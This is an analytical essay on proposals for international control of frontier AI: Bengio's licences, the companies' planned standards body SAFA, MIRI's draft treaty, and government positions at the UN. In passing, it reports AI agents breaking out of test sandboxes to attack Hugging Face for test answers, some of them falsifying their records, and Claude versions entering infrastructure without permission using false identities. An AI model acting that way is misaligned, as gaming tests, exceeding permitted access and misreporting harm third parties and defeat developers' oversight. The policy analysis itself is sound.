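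He still sought government action, however. On 13 October he and Hinton were among more than 400 people who signed an open letter with a more precise proposal than his speech had. Riehl (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, describes the letter's main proposal as an international body that would standardise how developers contain AI systems during tests and keep a record of failures. Developers would report every security incident in which containment failed, and the reports would eventually become public. Of the proposals Bengio has endorsed since the summer, this is the closest to one officials could set up quickly. Governments would share information about accidents, but the proposal would not set a limit on how much AI anyone may build.

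Bengio's interview with CBS News appeared on 24 November. "We're racing towards huge dangers," he said, and the network summarised his worry as society not being ready for what is coming. In September he had told AFP that society needed time to prepare. In November he added the word "racing", which he had used at the Council to describe something companies choose to do and could stop.

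## Plans from AI companies and from campaigners for a ban

Bengio was one of four people who briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. The other three run AI companies: Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic) and Clément Delangue (Hugging Face). They also want governments to act together, but on terms that would restrict their companies less than Bengio's licences would. Campaigners for a ban want a treaty that forbids anyone to build superintelligence, which is more than Bengio asked for in his speech, and one group has written a complete draft.

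### What the companies asked of the Security Council

Altman told the Council that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that people can align it (make it pursue what they intend), monitor it and keep it safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). This is close to Bengio's rule that developers must show a system is safe before they train it. But Bengio wants independent experts to judge the evidence, and Altman, in Xinhua's account, did not say who should. A company that judges its own evidence will usually find it good enough, as OpenAI presumably did with its sandboxes in July.

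Altman's requests to governments were more modest. He wanted common standards for measuring what frontier AI can do and how risky it is, and a fast, accurate system for reporting and classifying incidents. He also asked for a channel through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could warn one another about new threats. He said the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (BNN Bloomberg, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026).

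Amodei proposed three areas for cooperation:

1. narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons;
2. evaluation and verification systems, with which states could assess frontier AI and check whether others keep their commitments;
3. global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with a duty to notify others of incidents that matter for global security.

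The first would be easy to get, mostly because it would change little. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, already forbids states to develop such weapons by any method. The convention has no inspectors, and a new promise about AI would not add any. The second area is much more ambitious. Bengio's speech did not say how anyone would check on a government, so Amodei asked for more on verification than Bengio did.

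Delangue, whose company was the victim of the July attack, wanted the law to make developers share full agent traces, the records of everything an agent did. That would be an improvement on July, when outsiders saw the transcripts only because OpenAI invited them to. He also argued for more open-source AI, so that a few companies or countries do not hold all the power. Hugging Face makes money from open models, though that doesn't make him wrong. But more open-source AI is hard to combine with a licence or a ban, because no regulator can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

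### From an "IAEA for AI" to a private standards body

The companies' earlier plans were bolder. In May 2023 Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. Under their proposal, an international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how companies released their models. In February 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also suggested an agency like the IAEA to watch for unsafe projects. He also suggested a joint research centre like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and a body like the UN where many countries would have a say in how the technology is used.

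OpenAI's proposed version of the IAEA would have gone further than the real agency by inspecting the leading AI developers, including OpenAI. No nuclear-armed state has ever let an international agency inspect its weapons programme.

By the summer of 2026 the companies were working on something much smaller. On 14 July Hassabis proposed a standards body led by the United States, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were discussing such a body before Amodei publicly called on companies to coordinate their testing and auditing, as The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports. On 15 September, the day AFP interviewed Bengio,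 OpenAI confirmed the work, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

The AI safety group planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic has the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* says the companies plan to run it without government oversight and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

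Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sought federal oversight before planning their own standards body, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) reports that the White House considered a joint public and private regulator and drafted an executive order. The plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

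SAFA would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for reporting incidents. It would also turn the companies' voluntary safety promises into specific standards and decide who is qualified to audit them. The organisers have not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. A small centre in the US Commerce Department already does some of this work, but members of the working group doubt it has the resources.

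Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a working paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, quotes the scholar Andy Hall on what makes American self-regulation work: expert and independent assessment, consequences for staying out, participation broad enough to prevent free-riding, and backing from regulators, insurers or courts. Brokers and nuclear power companies both have such backing. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, works under a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. American nuclear utilities all joined an industry safety institute after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, but each still needed a federal licence.

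As planned, SAFA would do badly on most of Hall's tests. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers would probably be outside the first round of assessments, though SAFA's standards might cover them later if their models became capable enough. They would face no obvious penalty for staying out, and no regulator would enforce the rules. SAFA's independence is also a problem. The working group's possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, which investigated the July attack, though the companies had not yet approached everyone on the list. Few outsiders can check these companies, and it would be a pity if the best of them ended up advising a body the companies set up.

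Bengio told the Council that science must be truly independent of the companies. A standards body that three of them create and run would not meet that requirement. The companies usually argue that they are in a race and that whoever slows down alone will lose. Bengio replied, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*).

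SAFA partly addresses the race among AI developers. If the three leading American companies follow the same rules, none of them falls behind the other two by being careful. But the rules would not constrain Meta or Chinese developers, and tests before release would not have covered the unreleased model behind the July attack.

### Ferguson's case for détente

Ferguson, a historian, thinks two races are out of control, one between a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China. He compares the companies to the warring Mafia families of *The Godfather*, which is colourful but not very helpful. His argument about the two governments deserves attention because it is mainly about the risk of war and hardly depends on superintelligence.

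Ferguson starts from Mythos, a model that Anthropic held back from general release in April 2026 because it was so good at hacking. Its finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Ferguson thinks the United States would have such models at least six months before China did. He likens this to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the Americans had the atomic bomb. The Chinese leadership cannot count on American restraint, so it might act before the gap widens. Its most obvious move would be to take control of the waters around Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. That might not require an invasion, because China could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and dare the US Navy to object.

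Ferguson also argues that the United States cannot afford an arms race. Since 2024 it has spent more on interest than on defence, and the war with Iran has used up a large share of some of its munitions. He wants the two governments to use their joint dominance of advanced AI to set up a non-proliferation regime for models at the level of Mythos. He also wants the companies to make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. In his view such models "are not a consumer product".

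The weakest step is getting China to negotiate. Ferguson himself says the Soviet Union would not discuss limits on its strategic forces until it had caught up. He believes China will behave differently because it is behind and therefore exposed to attack. But the Soviet Union was also behind and exposed in 1946, and Stalin responded by building a bomb as fast as he could.

Ferguson's timetable is also tight. He cites Anthropic's estimate that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months, or between October 2026 and October 2027. The first American-Soviet talks on strategic arms took two and a half years to produce an agreement. Unless the two governments moved far faster, models that capable would spread before the regime existed. Ferguson also does not explain how either side would check on the other, which matters more for software than for missiles because a copy of a model fits on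 a few disks.

### The campaign for a ban on superintelligence

Andrea Miotti, who founded and runs the campaign group ControlAI, does not think that limiting the spread of such models is enough. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an essay for the online magazine Persuasion, Miotti (2026) argues that no country, including the United States, should build superintelligence. In Miotti's view, governments assume that people control the most dangerous weapons, but a superintelligent system would pursue its own objectives, and nobody has a method for keeping it under control. Even if a scientist found one, nothing would stop another company from going ahead without it.

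Miotti says a ban is practical because advanced AI depends on a large and visible industry. TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced chips, a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines needed to make them, and most leading designs come from Nvidia. The largest data centres use as much power as small cities, and researchers at the Federation of American Scientists have tracked the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates using freely available satellite images. Miotti wants the US to ban superintelligence at home and then organise an agreement based on "trust but verify". If anyone outside the agreement tried to build it, the members would respond with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. He thinks governments must act soon because better algorithms and chips could make such a project too small to detect within a few years.

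Some people doubt that rival powers would cooperate. Miotti replies that sceptics made the same objection to nuclear non-proliferation, and that no one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This is weak evidence, because fear of retaliation probably did more than any treaty to stop nuclear-armed states from using the bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also exempted five of those states, while Miotti wants no exceptions. His argument about political support is stronger. Susan Rice, a former Democratic national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, agree on little else, but both were among those who called for a prohibition in 2025.

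Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, answered in the same magazine, Persuasion, in July with *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*. He supports regulation of advanced AI but objects that nobody can say what Miotti's ban would cover, because no test separates a superintelligent system from an ordinary one, or research that leads to superintelligence from research that doesn't. He argues that a government that took the ban seriously would have to stop all of the research. Satellites could not identify violations either, he says, because a big data centre might be streaming films or processing Amazon orders. Yann LeCun has similarly compared regulating superintelligence now to regulating jet aircraft in the 1920s, before anyone had built one.

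Kaplan's point about definitions is strong, because a treaty needs a limit that inspectors can verify, and "smarter than people" is not one. LeCun's comparison is less persuasive, since nobody in the 1920s was spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build a jet aircraft within a few years, and a faulty jet would have killed only the people on or near it.

Kaplan is least convincing on whether AI systems can go wrong by themselves. He says they have no goals beyond their instructions and cites the attack on Hugging Face, where he says the program finished its assigned task and dutifully reported its results. He was writing a day after the news broke. He was right that the agents were trying to pass a test, but METR's investigation later showed that some had noted the attack was outside their task and that some had falsified their records.

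### A draft treaty, article by article

The most detailed attempt to answer the objection about definitions comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, argued in a 2025 book that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a fifteen-article treaty that would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades. They treat their numbers as guesses and say that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

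**Purpose and definitions (Articles I and II).** Each party promises not to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so anyone who exceeds the treaty's limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would therefore look for excess compute and would not have to measure intelligence.

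Under Article III, an Executive Council runs the agreement. Its first members are the United States and China. The council acts only by consensus, and either country can veto the decisions of the technical body that does the daily work. Other countries can join the agreement and may later get a seat on the council. This arrangement falls far short of what Bengio wants, which is for everyone to have a say in decisions that affect everyone.

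**Limits on training (Article IV).** The draft sets two main compute thresholds:

| Compute used to train a new model | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No permission needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing, after the technical body has had access to the code and data |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

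Further training of models that existed before the treaty would have a lower limit of 10²³ operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the maximum for new models. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded this maximum. People could keep using those models, but training another of that size would be banned. An American company would need a Chinese inspector's signature to train even a much smaller model, and it is difficult to imagine any American president accepting that.

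**Chips (Articles V to VII).** Within 120 days, every party has to move any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into declared sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit follows from the thresholds. Under good conditions, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ useful operations a second, so an undeclared cluster of that size would need about a week to reach the lower threshold of 10²² operations and about two years to reach the upper threshold of 10²⁴.

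At the declared sites, inspectors, cameras and power measurements would show whether the chips were running existing models, which would be allowed, or training new ones. If the technical body could not tell, the operator would have to switch the chips off. The parties would also track new chips from the factory onwards and normally refuse to sell any to countries outside the agreement. Private owners could keep their data centres.

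**Research (Articles VIII and IX).** Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a limit on compute alone would not stop AI from becoming more capable. The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips. Funding, teaching or publishing banned research would be illegal. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in organisations that seem risky. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to monitor.

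The research ban is probably the most troubling part of the draft for a democracy. The nearest precedent is the American law of 1946 that made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it, but far more people work on algorithms than ever worked on bombs. Kaplan's objection also applies here, because ideas can't be measured the way compute can. A follow-up from MIRI, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), looks at how to check a research ban but deliberately leaves aside which research it should cover, which scientists would need to know before they could obey it.

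**Finding cheats (Articles X and XI).** The parties may spy on one another with satellites and other technical means, and they promise asylum to whistleblowers. Any party can ask for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspicious site. The host must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's decision and must accept up to 20 such inspections a year.

A serious weakness is that the Council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, and its only members at first are the United States and China. Either could therefore refuse an inspection of its own territory. The Council also makes any formal finding that a party broke the treaty, so each country could apparently block a finding against itself. Baruch tried to prevent this in 1946 by demanding punishment that nobody could veto. The draft works around the problem by letting the two countries run their own intelligence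 operations and act on what they find.

Under Article XII, members would normally begin enforcement with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. If those fail, any member could sabotage a project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb the data centre, and the other parties would agree not to treat this as an act of aggression. Countries that never signed could also be targets. Scher and colleagues stress that force is a last resort and cite the Stuxnet computer worm and the 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as precedents.

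Those are precedents for strong states attacking a weaker one. The United States would very likely retaliate if China bombed a data centre in Texas, even if a treaty allowed the strike. The threat is credible against smaller countries, but enforcement between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, would depend on each continuing to believe that superintelligence would kill its own people too.

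**Review and withdrawal (Articles XIII to XV).** The technical body would test new models to see whether the limits needed tightening. The parties would hold a review conference every three years, but only the Council could amend the treaty. A country could leave only after giving 12 months' notice and either handing over its large chip clusters or making them permanently inoperable.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a paper about how such treaties should end, calls START perhaps the closest precedent. START required six months' notice and let the departing side keep its missiles. MIRI's clause is tougher because a country could otherwise join, build up its chips and leave. But a government leaving to build superintelligence has no reason to give up its chips, and MIRI acknowledges in the draft that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation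 Treaty.

### Who would be bound, and who would check

| Plan | Who would be bound | By what | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman and Amodei at the Security Council | States and AI companies | Common tests, incident reports, narrow bans such as one on AI for biological weapons | Not settled; Amodei wants systems that states can use |
| SAFA | Companies that take part | Standards for testing, reporting and audits | Approved auditors, perhaps SAFA itself |
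| OpenAI's "IAEA" of 2023 | Any project above a threshold | Safety standards and limits on release | International inspectors |
| Bengio's speech | All companies and states | Licences and proof of safety | Independent experts |
| Ferguson | The United States, China and the leading companies | Limits on the spread and public release of the strongest models | Not stated |
| Miotti | Member states, with pressure on the rest | A ban on superintelligence | Governments, using satellites and chip supply chains |
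| Scher and colleagues | Every state, including those that do not sign | Limits on compute, chips and research | A technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors and intelligence services |

The companies and the campaigners disagree about the final goal, but they could start with the same steps. MIRI's draft comes with a possible route to the full treaty. It starts with a joint American and Chinese declaration and a promise by both countries not to be first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, banks or hospitals, followed by secure lines between officials and advance notice of large training runs. Altman asked for something very similar to the secure lines, and nothing in Amodei's three areas conflicts with the other early steps. Neither of them asked the Council for the final stage of MIRI's route, in which their companies would have to stop training frontier models.

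## Governments that favour international rules

At the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, 128 of the 194 speakers mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a post from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. Days before the session opened, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had named runaway AI as one of "three existential threats", along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality.

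A government can mention AI in a speech without committing to anything, and few of these governments proposed anything that would bind them or the companies. Most were reacting to the same incidents as Bengio in the same few weeks, rather than to his call, and several had started before AFP published his interview.

### Canada, Germany and the European Commission

On 16 September, the day the interview appeared, the Canadian and German governments awarded CAN$300 million (US$216 million) to LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, about seven times the $30 million it started with. The grant was not a response to the interview, because AFP spoke to Bengio only the day before the announcement, according to RTL Today, and a grant of this size takes longer than that to arrange. The money supports his research into AI that is safe by design and does not directly advance treaties or licences. It was also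 much easier to agree on than a treaty, because the two governments did not have to persuade a rival or restrict a company.

Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, has talked repeatedly about working with the European Union on AI safety. On 16 September he attended the annual speech in Strasbourg by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. She said she would invite the world's largest AI labs to discuss "how we can support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier". Pacing the frontier means keeping AI from advancing faster than people can make it safe. AFP's article quotes the speech, so von der Leyen was not responding to the article.

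Bengio had told AFP that every company must comply with future restrictions. Von der Leyen offered to support what the companies were already doing, which presumably included the standards body that OpenAI had confirmed the day before. Her approach is defensible, because the companies know more about their unreleased models than any official does, and talks can begin at once, while a new law takes years. But the offer was mild given that she heads an institution that can fine AI companies under EU law, and talks alone give a company little reason to do anything it doesn't want to do.

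### The leaders' call of 21 September

Five days later, von der Leyen put her name to something firmer. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) carried the signatures of 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission. Carney signed it, as did Chancellor Friedrich Merz of Germany, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese of Australia and the leaders of Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. They made three requests:

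1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who get enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

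The leaders referred to warnings from "leading scientists and executives", probably including Bengio, but they did not name him or ask for licences. Their first request covers about half of his rule on proof of safety, since it leaves out training. Their second is close to his proposal for shared incident reports.

The third request is the closest any group of governments came in September to the kind of body people mean by "an IAEA for AI". Unlike a compute threshold, a capability threshold would be defined by something a model can do, such as breaking into a well-defended network. But the leaders did not say what states should do after meeting, and a promise to "explore" an institution does not commit anyone to creating one.

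The leaders first asked companies to adopt "mandatory" tests, which is odd because a test is only mandatory if a law requires it. Almost all the signatories lead governments or serve in them, and von der Leyen heads the body that drafts EU laws, so they could have proposed such a law to their own parliaments.

*Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, in the French IT magazine Le Monde Informatique, notes that the United States, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Japan and South Korea had not signed when the call appeared. Russia had not signed either, so at the launch the signatories included none of the five permanent members of the Security Council, the same five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons. The magazine rightly warns against treating a missing signature as opposition. France's absence is particularly hard to interpret because its foreign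 minister was about to chair the Security Council's meeting on the same subject.

In *Statement*, a response from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the leaders' appeals for pacing and coordination but said the situation was urgent enough to require practical solutions.

### The Security Council meeting

France held the Council's monthly rotating presidency in September. On 14 September, the day before Bengio spoke to AFP, a French diplomatic source told reporters that a meeting on AI was likely the following week, according to Boursorama's *IA* (2026). The interview therefore did not prompt the meeting, although Bengio spoke at it by invitation.

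Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, gave two reasons for calling it in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), an essay for the journal Le Grand Continent. The first was the attack on Hugging Face, which he called a French-American platform. The second was a series of accidents at Anthropic. Several versions of its model Claude, which were not supposed to have internet access, got into a company's infrastructure without permission and tried to release malicious code using false identities. Both developers had promised to make their models more secure. Barrot added that governments knew only about the incidents reported to them and that it would be naive to think there were no others.

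Barrot writes that OpenAI's agents broke in to steal the answers to their test, but according to METR's evidence, that was not their main motive. His argument depends only on the fact that they left the environment their developers set for them and attacked someone else.

France and Liberia gave reasons why the Security Council, which deals with war and peace, should handle accidents at private companies. France argued that AI makes it easier to get dual-use expertise, knowledge that can serve peaceful or harmful ends, in cyber security, biology and chemistry. Liberia's ambassador went further, saying that any technology affecting war, sovereignty and geopolitical stability is "squarely within the purview of the Council", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). He also warned against regulating AI too much or too little.

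The Council first debated AI in 2023. The United Nations lists a briefing in December 2024, which the American Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, was due to chair. South Korea presided over another debate in September 2025, recorded in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). According to the Center on International Cooperation, however, the 2026 meeting was the first to deal specifically with safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control.

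The UN Security Council can bind all UN members at once, without each of them having to ratify a treaty. It did this in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which required every country to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution on dangerous AI would be the quickest legal route to a worldwide rule. It would need nine votes out of 15 and no veto from a permanent member, so the United States, China or Russia could block it alone.

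Barrot proposed a slower approach. According to 尚 and 谭 (2026) in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, he said in his speech that AI should not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control its risks. He urged countries to write common rules within the UN, strengthen oversight and create a global mechanism for governing AI. In his essay a month later, he called the meeting the first step in an effort that would take time but was "irreversible". Calling it irreversible seems optimistic, since governments have reversed a good deal of nuclear arms control in the past 25 years, even though it was set out in treaties already in force.

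The British Foreign Secretary, Miliband, told the Council that governments must make sure that AI is safe and AI companies are transparent, and must become better at preventing accidents. He said people would get the full benefits of AI only once regulation was in place, which challenged the common view that regulation and progress conflict. But he spoke generally about governments' duties, and his remarks could describe a purely national system. Barrot's rules and Miliband's regulation would both be compatible with Bengio's licences, but either could also end up much weaker than them.

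Outside the chamber that day, Albanese told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had accessed an Australian government database of health statistics. Australia learned of this only months later, according to a headline in The News International. Albanese had signed the call for shared incident reports two days earlier, and the case is a clear example of why governments want them. Australia is a close American ally and could take the delay fairly calmly. A government on worse terms with Washington might reasonably have suspected espionage if it had found an American company's agent among its health records.

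### China's case for rules under the United Nations

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that no major power should use its lead in AI to pursue "digital hegemony" and that AI should be "a shared asset for all humanity". He called for more cooperation on open-source AI and for public regulation and oversight of technology companies. He also asked countries to give equal weight to development and security, which is the core of China's position.

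Chinese officials had been making this case for some time. At the launch of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to every member state, China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, said that governance should rest on sovereign equality and protect every country's right to develop AI (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). He said that countries should participate, decide and benefit equally, and that nobody should use AI to maintain hegemony. In May 2026, China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, connected AI with the UN's development goals at a meeting of states that want to help poorer countries build their own AI capacity (Fu, 2026).

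On this view, safety rules written by the leading countries could lock in their lead. A poor country without frontier AI has little reason to accept limits on building it unless it gets something in return. States without nuclear weapons made the same argument about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. On AI, China is speaking for the states that want access, although it is one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states under that treaty.

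The argument also serves Chinese interests. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models, so more open-source cooperation would help them, and a rule against technological hegemony could be used against American restrictions on selling chips to China. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and many developing countries with no AI companies to promote have the same complaint. But the right to develop AI conflicts with Bengio's first demand, that no country should build AI capable of large-scale harm, unless the right excludes dangerous systems. The right to nuclear energy has a similar exception, since a state may not use it to make a bomb. Open-source AI would make such an exception as hard to enforce as a licence or a ban.

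The Chinese authorities released their AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 on 14 September. It updates the classification of AI risks and recommends technical countermeasures and ways to govern AI, according to *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Global Times, a state newspaper. The next day a foreign ministry spokesperson said that the UN should be the main channel for global AI governance and that China took seriously both the risks inherent in AI and the secondary ones. The framework and the statement both came before AFP published its interview with Bengio, so they were not responses to him.

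The framework consists of recommendations, but China also has binding rules at home. Since 2023, companies there have had to register many public AI services with the authorities and pass a security assessment before launching them. This is closer to a licence than what most countries have. However, the assessments deal largely with what a chatbot might say about politics and other sensitive subjects, so they provide very little evidence about whether an agent would escape from its sandbox.

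China's top leadership is also paying attention to AI. Fudan University (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping gave the keynote address at that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, which included a high-level meeting on global governance. Chinese companies have been less visible in the debate at the UN. On 23 September Zhang wrote that DeepSeek and Moonshot, two leading Chinese developers, were expected to brief the Security Council, but neither is among the invited speakers whom 尚 and 谭 list. Ambassadors can promise that companies will accept oversight, but the Council would have learned more by asking the people who train the models how they contain them.

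### National control and independent checks

Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that people must keep control of AI, but he thought each state should decide on its own controls. He also thought any international dialogue should be inclusive, take place between governments and proceed by consensus.

| | Signatories of the 21 September call | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | Governments, through common standards and perhaps a new institution | All states on equal terms, with the UN as the main channel | Each state for itself |
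| Who checks companies | Independent evaluators | Public authorities | National authorities |
| What other countries get | Shared incident reports, expertise and trusted evaluation | A right to develop AI, open-source cooperation and help with capacity | A say in a dialogue that works by consensus |

The Russian position has some merit, since licensing works well at national level, as it does for nuclear power stations, and countries want different things from AI. But national licensing fails across borders. In the Australian case, an agent run by an American company got into a database in another country, and no Australian licence would have covered it. Requiring consensus would also give every participant a veto. In May, the nuclear review conference ended without a final document because of disagreement over a sentence about Iran. Talks strictly between governments would leave little room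 for the independent experts Bengio wants to rely on.

China and the signatories of the September call both want companies to accept public oversight and poorer countries to benefit, and both are willing to use the UN. They differ mainly over outside access to AI systems. The signatories want qualified evaluators to have enough access to a company's systems to assess the risks, and they want an institution that makes verification possible. China stresses sovereign equality, which could mean that every country accepts the same inspectors or that no country has to accept any. Ma and Fu did not say which, and a treaty would have to settle the question.

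Russia's position on national control is closer to that of the United States than to China's. The American representative warned the Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

### The Secretary-General's one-year deadline

Guterres made a more specific request on 23 November, when he asked member states at an AI safety summit in Barbados to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. He argued that humanity needed international oversight to keep control of the technology, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

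The summit also showed that many smaller countries want access to compute in exchange. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, and proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of compute. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said each country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. International controls are compatible with this wider access as long as any limits apply only to very large training runs, because a shared regional pool would be far too small for those.

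The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account, and that AI needed the same standard, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Bengio had named the same three industries there two months earlier. Of these officials, Guterres came closest to repeating Bengio's argument, whether or not he took it from him. But he asked for common baselines, common ways to evaluate and verify risks, and a framework, rather than licences.

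In the same speech, he repeated his call for negotiations on a legally binding instrument, but only for lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person deciding. In 2023 he had asked states to conclude such a treaty by 2026, yet with five weeks of that year left he was still asking them to start negotiating. That does not bode well for his new deadline, which his successor will inherit because his own term ends on 31 December.

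After a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron held in Paris, the British government said it wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported on 9 November. Britain will chair the G20, a smaller forum of large economies, that year. The United States, China and Russia are all members, which is an advantage over the September call. But the G20's declarations are not legally binding, and its members normally adopt them by consensus.

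### Binding rules without the United States

None of these governments proposed a binding international rule on frontier AI that others could sign. Barrot's common rules and Guterres's framework might become binding later, but neither man said what a government or company would have to do, or what would happen if it refused. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in 2024. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not apply to activities that protect national security.

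These governments' strongest rules are domestic, and the EU's reach furthest beyond its borders. Under its AI Act of 2024, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the Commission. The Act applies to American and Chinese companies that offer their models in the EU, a market of about 450 million people that few would willingly give up. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue.

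But the AI Act regulates models that developers put on the market and exempts those they use only for research and development before release, such as OpenAI's July model. A company can also keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did with a new model in 2024, citing uncertainty about the rules. The Commission can therefore influence what Europeans buy and, to some extent, how companies test products they sell everywhere, but it has little influence over work inside a San Francisco laboratory.

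The signatories of the September call also include the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten. His country has unusual power over the AI industry because ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, is based there. The Netherlands could in theory refuse export licences for machines that would make chips for unlicensed AI projects, but this would start a trade war with the United States. The United States could retaliate by blocking exports of the machines' light source, a crucial component that ASML makes in San Diego. The leaders did not suggest anything like this in September.

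Governments that favour international rules could write a treaty among themselves and hope that the others join later. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 is an encouraging precedent. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, but most countries joined, destroyed tens of millions of mines and largely stopped the legal trade in them. Ireland, South Africa and Kazakhstan, all signatories of the AI call, belong to the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, but no nuclear-armed state does, and the treaty has not removed any warheads. Dozens of countries made or used landmines, so a treaty without the great powers could still cover much of the problem. But the most capable AI models come from a handful of companies in the United States and China, so the nuclear treaty is the better guide.

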